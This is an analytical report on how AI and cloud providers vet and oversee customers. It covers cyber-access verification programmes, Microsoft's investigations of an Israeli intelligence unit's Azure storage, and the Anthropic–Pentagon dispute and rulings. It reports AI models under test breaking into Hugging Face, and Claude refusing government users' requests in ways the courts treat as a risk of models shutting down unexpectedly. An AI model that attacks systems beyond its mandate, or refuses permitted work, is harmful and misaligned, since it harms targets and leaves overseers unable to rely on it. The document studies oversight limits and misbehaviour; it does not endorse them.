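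Anthropic requires members to accept data retention, and by default its staff may review flagged text. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) were ineligible under an early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Anthropic now admits them if they hold one of its temporary exemptions, but only for internal work. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires, so the only Bedrock customers who can currently join are those that Anthropic has exempted from retention.

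Both companies restrict how members can use their access to serve outside customers. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and sends firms with outside customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic can approve a security firm whose staff use Claude for clients, but the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

### Google's addendum

Accepting Google Cloud's Advanced AI Safety Addendum, which introduces logging for the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models, involves a much lighter check. The person who accepts it for each project needs a permission included in Google Cloud's administrator role for AI services, and must confirm that they have authority to bind the organisation.

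This can prevent a later argument over whether the company agreed to the logging. It doesn't show what the project is for, and Google doesn't require the administrator to say. The addendum also covers some Opus and Sonnet models, but only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's programme. A security team on Google Cloud therefore has to pass Anthropic's verification, accept Google's addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

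### What the programmes borrow from banks

Banks have made know-your-customer checks for decades because the law requires them to look for money laundering. A bank verifies the customer's identity and, for a company, finds out who ultimately owns or controls it. A common threshold for ownership is a 25% stake. The bank also asks what the account is for, so that it knows what activity to expect. While the account is open, it compares payments with the expected activity and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. Riskier customers, such as senior politicians, get enhanced checks, which may include questions about where their money came from.

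| What a bank does | Closest step in the cyber programmes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity | ID documents, business registration | Mostly covers the applicant, not each later user |
| Finds the owners | Business verification | Neither company's guidance lists ownership records among the evidence |
| Makes enhanced checks | The higher tiers | Some evidence is the customer's own word |
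| Reviews transactions | Abuse monitoring | The provider can't see whether the target gave permission |

The first gap drew criticism before these programmes existed. When OpenAI introduced a general verification process for organisations in April 2025, Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), pointed out that it verified the organisation and not the individual users. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users help a little, since Red Team customers may add only members of the team named in their application.

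The last gap is harder to close. A bank can see the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. An AI provider may see that a customer is probing a hospital's network, but it can't see any contract in which the hospital agreed to this.

The comparison with banks also makes the AI companies' checks seem more binding than they are. The law requires banks to make these checks and regulators supervise them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules and can relax them when customers complain.

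### Stolen and resold access

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because the model refuses fewer requests, so both companies have tightened sign-in. Anthropic's Defense Access has allowed only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow static keys. A seven-day limit would have cut the three weeks of misuse in the September stolen-key case by at least two thirds, unless the criminals could also steal the replacement key. OpenAI by default accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has listed, so a copied key alone is of little use elsewhere. These measures do not help if the thief controls a computer that the customer uses for its approved work.

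Attackers can also buy access from illegal resellers instead of stealing it themselves. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers handing more of the work to machines. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

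This shows that criminals can buy access to models, but not that verified customers are passing on theirs, because the resellers may be using ordinary or stolen accounts. The reference to open models matters at least as much, because an attacker who can download a good enough model has no reason to go through an identity check. The programmes therefore protect the public only to the extent that the restricted models are better than those anyone can download.

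OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries makes enforcement easier, because OpenAI can close an unapproved reseller's account for reselling without proving what the reseller's customers did with the model. The rule won't persuade an illegal reseller to apply for approval.

### Hidden owners

Anthropic had long barred customers in certain countries, including China, but a company there could get access through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the bar to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a barred country.

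Enforcing this takes more than a registration number. A public register may trace ownership only as far as a holding company in a third country. Control is even harder to establish than ownership because it can rest on a loan or a private agreement that appears in no register. A company that was eligible when it signed up might also be sold a month later. OpenAI's cyber terms address this by requiring customers to report material changes to the information they gave, but this relies on customers being willing to comply.

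Banks struggle with the same problem even though they can demand ownership documents. Anthropic could reasonably ask for such documents for Red Team Access, which has fewer applicants and higher risk. Asking every API customer for them would bring back the friction that OpenAI removed in 2022.

### Delays, refusals and mistakes

Some applicants are approved quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company reported that Anthropic approved them instantly, but OpenAI refused them after they had passed Persona's identity check. These are single cases, and people with problems are more likely to post.

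OpenAI has admitted that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from an unstated number of individual Blue members. It asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of success. One member wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the second check found them ineligible after more than a month of approved use. OpenAI's support staff cannot override such a decision or explain the checks behind it. Secrecy makes the checks harder to game, but an honest applicant can't correct an error without knowing what it is. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with better evidence.

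New firms have the most difficulty qualifying for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also produce a recent client reference, report or statement of work. A skilled tester whose firm is less than a year old can still qualify by finding a flaw and having the firm credited for it, which seems fair. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tier at either company, however skilled they are. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

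Refusals can badly hurt defenders in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to a downloadable Chinese model, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). Even a two-day approval is too slow for a company that applies for access only once an attack is under way.

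Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and ten of them are criminals. A check stops nine of the ten but also wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants, or about 500 people. The share of criminals falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 members. That is a large improvement over giving everyone the same access, but the criminal who gets through now has a more helpful model than before. These figures are invented, and neither company publishes the real ones.

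Applicants also give the provider or its contractor sensitive information, which may include passports, selfies, the names of a company's testing team, and perhaps a redacted report on weaknesses in its systems. Anyone who stole these records would learn which people have access to powerful hacking tools and where they work. For Specialized Access, a power company outside the US might also hesitate to apply because the US government takes part in the review. Providers could reduce the risk from theft by deleting the documents after a decision and keeping only the result, but this would make forged applications harder to investigate.

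### What approval proves later

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks can confirm that a testing firm exists, that a real person applied on its behalf and that it has done this kind of work before. If one of its employees asks a model for a way into a hospital's network, the request is more likely to be legitimate than the same request from an unknown account. The provider still doesn't know whether the hospital agreed to be tested, or whether the employee has a private motive.

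Checking the target as well as the customer would help. Anthropic already requires applicants who use a cloud service to prove that they administer the account by running a command in it. A provider could ask for similar proof of control over a website or network before helping to attack it. If the system belongs to somebody else, the owner could confirm permission directly to the provider. These checks would slow testers down and reveal to the provider which organisations were about to be tested, so they probably make sense only for the most dangerous work.

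These checks would be less useful for enforcing clauses against surveillance. Security testers can show accreditations, certificates and public credits for past discoveries, and a target can say whether it agreed to a test. But a company that analyses phone calls could pass every identity and ownership check and still track people who never consented.

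## Investigating a customer without reading its data: Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft already knew that the Israeli military was its customer, so identity checks would not have helped. The company said it did not know what one intelligence unit was storing on Azure, its cloud platform, and its privacy commitments stopped it from opening the files. It investigated twice in 2025 without reading them. Microsoft found no breach in the first review, but in the second it found enough evidence to cut off some services.

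### The review of May 2025

According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press (AP) reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The New Arab reports that AP also cited internal Microsoft data linking several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military.

Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 May that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. It said they found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. But Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation, as Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for AP.

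Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. Neither limit explains what the review missed, because the files at issue were on Microsoft's own servers.

### What the journalists reported

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and leaked Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained.

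By this account, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both organisations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. The unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and now wanted to store "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources also insisted that the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

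The documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cyber security, that it had never known of such surveillance, and that claims about its leaders' involvement were false. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it acted within international law to counter terrorism. After publication, the IDF also denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May, and even harder to reconcile with what Microsoft found next.

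### The second review

On 15 August Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would examine the new allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, but it continued its cyber security work for Israel.

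Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The investigators instead reviewed Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith specifically mentioned evidence of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

| | First review | Second review |
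|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Microsoft and an unnamed outside law firm | Covington, with a technical consulting firm |
| Main question | Did anyone use Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or break its terms? | Did a military unit store mass-surveillance recordings on Azure? |
| Evidence described | Interviews with dozens of employees, documents | Financial records, internal documents, emails, messages |
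| Result | No evidence of a breach | Evidence for parts of the allegation |
| What Microsoft published | A statement | A letter to staff and a later summary |

Microsoft commissioned both reviews. It hired Covington much as IBM hires firms to audit its customers, but Covington was also examining Microsoft's own files. Microsoft had an interest in the findings because those files might show that its managers had known about the recordings.

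Microsoft had promised to publish the factual findings once the review was complete. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, describes the evidence in two sentences that add almost nothing to Smith's letter. It doesn't address who at Microsoft knew what the unit was storing. The summary falls well short of the findings that EFF, an American digital rights group, had asked Microsoft to release a month earlier, along with Amnesty International and others.

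### What business records can prove

Cloud companies charge for storage by volume and location, so Microsoft could check directly whether the ministry kept thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands. Subscription records could show which unit held an account, if the unit had registered it openly. Emails might also reveal what kind of data the unit stored. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, which made the nature of the files "pretty clear".

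But you can't tell from a bill what a file contains. Those 11,500 terabytes could be intercepted calls, drone video or ordinary backups, and the conversion to 200 million hours assumes that all of it is audio. To establish that the unit was recording civilians in bulk rather than suspects, somebody would have to listen to the calls or talk to people who knew how the unit collected them. The claim about air strikes depended on Israeli intelligence sources, and Microsoft couldn't confirm it from its accounts.

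Usage figures can also help test whether an allegation is plausible. The reporters' conversion implies about 57 megabytes per hour of audio. If the unit stored a million calls an hour, averaging three minutes each, it would add about 2.9 terabytes an hour and reach 11,500 terabytes in less than six months. The unit had reportedly been using the system since 2022, so it probably fell short of its target, deleted older recordings or compressed them more heavily. Microsoft has not published its records of monthly storage growth, which could help settle this.

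Microsoft decided on the suspension before it could prove every part of the story, then gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. IBM similarly charges for a whole server unless the customer produces valid reports. This approach lets the provider avoid reading the customer's files, but an innocent customer may struggle to prove its compliance if those files are secret. Microsoft has not disclosed whether the ministry offered any explanation.

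### Why the first review missed it

The May statement was mostly about whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza. A reviewer looking for a link to air strikes could easily overlook a large storage account, since storing a recording is several steps away from using it to choose a target. But the statement also cleared the ministry of breaking any of Microsoft's terms, a much wider claim than the review could support.

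The employees who knew the most may also have said little. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli managers were fully open with head office about the ministry's use of its systems. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that some of the Microsoft employees on the project had served in Unit 8200. These allegations come from unnamed people, and Microsoft has not disclosed whom it interviewed for the first review.

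Secrecy in Israel can't fully explain why Microsoft's first review missed what the unit was storing. The leaked documents were Microsoft's own, and according to the reporters, they showed company leaders discussing the partnership as a business opportunity worth hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. AP had already reported the link between the unit and several subscriptions, so Microsoft had the customer's name and usage data in May. It lacked a specific claim about what the unit was storing, and apparently didn't find one in its own files. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by the Quaker campaigning organisation AFSC, calls the later cut-off an admission that Microsoft's checks had failed. That seems a fair description of the first review.

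### Fifty days to move the data

In the fifty days between the Guardian's article and the cut-off, Israel allegedly moved the data out of the Netherlands, according to Engadget's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its data centers for mass surveillance*. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a Guardian report that the unit planned to move some of its call databases to Amazon Web Services.

Israeli military officials gave a similar account, telling the Israeli press that the unit had expected the decision, backed up its data and suffered no operational damage (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). They had reason to play down the loss, but the timing makes the claim believable. Copying 11,500 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 11 days.

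The cut-off therefore probably ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself. An immediate suspension would have made the move harder, but it would also have cut a military off from its data based on a newspaper article, before Microsoft had checked anything. Microsoft could hardly have investigated in secret either, because the article had already alerted the unit.

The restrictions may have had an unintended consequence. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that they were complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors wanted to use against him.

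### Too little, or too much

Employees and outside activists had been protesting for months before the cut-off. A Microsoft engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft disables services for Israeli military after investigation* describes a sit-in that protesters held at Smith's office in August. Two employees lost their jobs after the sit-in, according to Globes. The effect of the protests is difficult to separate from that of the reporting. The review came nine days after the Guardian's article and before the sit-in, but Microsoft had cited employees' concerns when it published the first review.

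Many critics thought the cut-off too narrow. One told SiliconANGLE that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of the contract in place. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to investigate all its sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025) published a joint letter to Microsoft with other rights groups that October. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that, a year after the protests at headquarters, organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military.

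The critics are right that Microsoft acted late, though it did at least act. Its enforcement may also have been too limited, but that depends on what other units were doing, which Microsoft's published evidence doesn't show. EFF also asked Amazon about its services to Israel, and Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

Microsoft's refusal to read the files deserves more sympathy than it got. Hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties also rent cloud storage, and if Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever the press reported a serious accusation, a hostile government or a business rival would have a reason to make one. Microsoft could have asked the ministry to let an independent examiner see a sample, but an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to agree.

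The ministry's argument concerns security and who gets to judge it. Several intelligence sources believed the recordings had stopped attacks, and the IDF maintains that it acts lawfully. Neither claim, even if true, settles whether the contract was broken, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians whether or not it works. Berger, a legal scholar, thinks technology companies should refuse to support abusive surveillance but warns them against ending programmes that are lawful and justified. If companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them. Berger also asks how far refusing support should extend, since an intelligence unit uses Word and Excel too.

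Some of that withdrawal seems to have happened. Globes reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026. People in the industry believe that those companies' contracts with Israel give the government more freedom over data and are harder for the companies to cancel. If so, the customer has moved to providers with less power to enforce a use policy. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

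### Changes at Microsoft in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, left in May 2026 after the investigation of the office's work with the ministry. Several managers in its governance department also left, according to Globes, and Microsoft France took over the office temporarily. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also links Haimovich's departure to the investigation. Microsoft announced only that he was leaving and declined to comment on the Globes report.

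Microsoft's June summary left the findings of the previous September unchanged and set out five areas of reform. Microsoft is tightening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and it will review how its use policies apply when a project grows or circumstances change. The second reform fits this case because a contract that began as a cyber security project could pass an initial check. Microsoft will also re-examine how it manages security clearances outside the United States, which could matter a great deal if employees with a foreign government's clearance are not allowed to tell head office what they have seen.

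Under the other two reforms, employees will get more guidance on the use policies and can now report suspected misuse of Microsoft's technology through a dedicated channel, anonymously if they wish.

Some shareholders want evidence that the checks work. At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, more than 26% of votes supported a proposal for a report on whether customers use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that shareholders with more than $300 million of Microsoft stock filed the proposal again, for a vote on 8 December 2026. The earlier filers held $80 million of stock.

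### Why investigators need tip-offs

Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The new reporting channel is limited because it is open to Microsoft's employees, while the people who knew most about the recordings worked for Israeli intelligence. A provider that wants to hear from a customer's staff, or from people the customer has harmed, needs a channel that outsiders can find and trust. Anthropic's discovery of the pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic also began with outside researchers.

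Usage data alone would rarely have been enough to start such an inquiry, because most customers with unusually large storage accounts would be innocent, as are most customers a classifier flags. A tip that names the customer, the data centre and the type of file narrows the search to one account.

Software companies have long paid informants. In 2007 BSA, a trade group for software makers, raised its top American reward for reports of unlicensed business software from $200,000 to $1 million. The size of a reward depends on how much the accused company pays, so the unpaid licence fees in effect fund the scheme. An AI provider recovers no unpaid fees from a customer it catches tracking people, so it would have to fund the rewards itself. It would also have to expect false reports from people who hold a grudge or want the money.

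Billing records could help it filter those reports, even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), because a provider can count text without keeping it. Suppose a former employee reports that a company uses a model to translate 100,000 intercepted calls a day. If each call takes about 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that providers charge for), the company should be using around 100 million tokens a day. If the provider bills it for only two million tokens a day, the report is wrong or badly exaggerated. A bill for 110 million would fit the report without proving it, and would justify asking the company for an explanation.

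## Customers the provider cannot observe: Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon

When journalists accused Microsoft's military customer, Microsoft could examine its own bills and emails. Anthropic knew much less about how the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War) used Claude on classified networks, because other organisations controlled the machines. In early 2026, a question reportedly asked about one military operation helped turn a contract negotiation into a ban on Anthropic.

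### The route through Palantir and Amazon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, which builds data analysis software for the military. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was available for classified work on Palantir's platform and Amazon's Top Secret Cloud.

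The partners had to accept a looser usage policy than ordinary customers did. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system can choose and attack a target without a human decision.

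Outsiders had trouble finding out what else the policy prohibited. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* that Anthropic also ruled out "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses, meaning those involving physical force. The court's description of the policy doesn't mention this ban. That description is probably more reliable because it rests on sworn statements, but it isn't a full list of the terms.

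### What Anthropic could see or switch off

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work described the company's access in detail to the California court, and the government did not dispute their account.

| | Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anthropic receives them | Anthropic cannot view them |
| Monitoring software | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
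| Cutting off a customer | Anthropic can suspend the account | Anthropic cannot shut down the model |
| Changing the model | Anthropic decides | Anthropic must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test first |

The two bans were therefore promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The company had an interest in stressing this, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable Claude during a military operation. But the government had a strong incentive to produce evidence of such access, and by the summer it had stopped defending its accusation.

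Anthropic sounded better informed in the press. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* quotes a spokesperson saying the company worked closely with its partners "to ensure compliance". A source told Axios Anthropic was confident the military had always followed its policy. If Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the risk scores, that confidence probably came from what its partners and the Pentagon had told it.

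Anthropic had some influence before delivery because it could train a model to refuse certain tasks. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In one case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

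Training works even when nobody at the company is monitoring requests, but models, like classifiers, often can't infer a request's purpose from its text.

### A question about the Venezuela raid

In early January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation, but Axios couldn't confirm what Claude did. Albergotti reports that officials following the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software, but he doubts that it played a meaningful part.

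People disagree about what happened next. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that the question suggested the company might not approve. In Albergotti's account, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular meetings. The executive took this as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic called the account false and said it had held only "routine discussions on strictly technical matters" with its partners.

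The same conversation appears to have come up in the California case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, stated that in a conversation with a software supplier, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the ethics of the operation or something else. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

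If Anthropic did ask Palantir, the official's complaint adds to the evidence that Anthropic couldn't see for itself, because a company with access to the logs would have had less need to ask. Asking is also about the mildest check a supplier can make. Audit clauses in software licences go much further, and the customers who fought them in court mostly argued about their scope.

The official told Axios that the Pentagon would have to reconsider its partnership with any company that put an operation at risk, and another promised to make Anthropic "pay a price", as Gioino reports. Military officials told Albergotti that suppliers should not dictate how the Pentagon uses technology during operations.

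They also worried that a commander relying on Palantir's software could discover halfway through an operation that a supplier's terms forbid it. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. That would be a bad arrangement in a battle, but it would have applied only to exceptions to two specific bans, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions.

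A contract could address much of this worry by letting the supplier ask questions only after an operation and barring it from withdrawing service during one. Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off, so it could hardly have withdrawn the model during the raid anyway.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

The dispute over terms began before the raid. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

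Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It kept the surveillance ban because, it argued, AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The first reason resembles an ordinary safety warning. Albergotti points out that the maker of a fighter jet might warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force, but wouldn't demand a guarantee that no pilot would exceed it. The second reason is a judgement that the law permits too much, which is harder for a government to accept from a supplier.

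Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. This conflicted with the first threat, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

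Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said it supported all lawful national security uses apart from the two exceptions.

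The Pentagon's formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter announcing it on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". He probably would not have done this if he believed the company was likely to sabotage military systems.

The agreement at stake was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it with concerns. Any provider thinking of questioning a government customer will notice that the possible loss was many times the value of the agreement.

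### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One law requires challenges to go straight to the appeals court in Washington, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, before Judge Lin in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing while the case continued.

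The final rulings came a month apart and disagreed on most of the important points.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
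| Notice given to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, and Lin did not think this justified such broad penalties. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

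Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington in case No. 26-1049, gave three main reasons why the Pentagon could treat Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model. Those restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing work for government users. And a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

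Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This and Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't shut Claude down can both be true, because a model may refuse a task due to its training without anyone at the company intervening. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

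The worry about refusals is reasonable, but it applies to every AI company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work before using it. These tests should reveal many unwanted refusals, although they cannot cover everything that might happen in a war.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

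The two rulings can stand together because they concern separate designations, and neither court has to follow the other. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of the government and the order barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated business. The judges still disagree about why the government acted, and a higher court may have to settle that.

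On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

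Critics of the Washington ruling focus on its broad interpretation of the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's words suggested a narrower purpose. The technology trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision expands what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

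The ruling could also discourage providers from checking how the military uses their models. The majority cited a dispute about one operation as one of its reasons, even though Anthropic had not tried to stop it. A provider that asks a military customer about a possible breach may now fear that the government will use the question as evidence against it.

### OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon

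OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The deal relied on three practical safeguards. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would operate its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved.

Running a model only in the cloud keeps it off weapons. A drone that may lose its connection can't depend on a model in a data centre. But a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network, so the restriction makes autonomous weapons harder to build without ruling them out.

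If the safety software can block requests or send alerts to OpenAI, it could give the company a safeguard that Anthropic lacked. Cleared staff could then investigate an alert without exposing secrets to the public. But they might not be allowed to tell uncleared managers what they found, so OpenAI would need a procedure for acting on a warning that most of its leaders could not read.

Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press and later became part of the California case. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his opinion is hardly neutral. But a serious objection to the arrangement is that lawful surveillance may look like ordinary data analysis.

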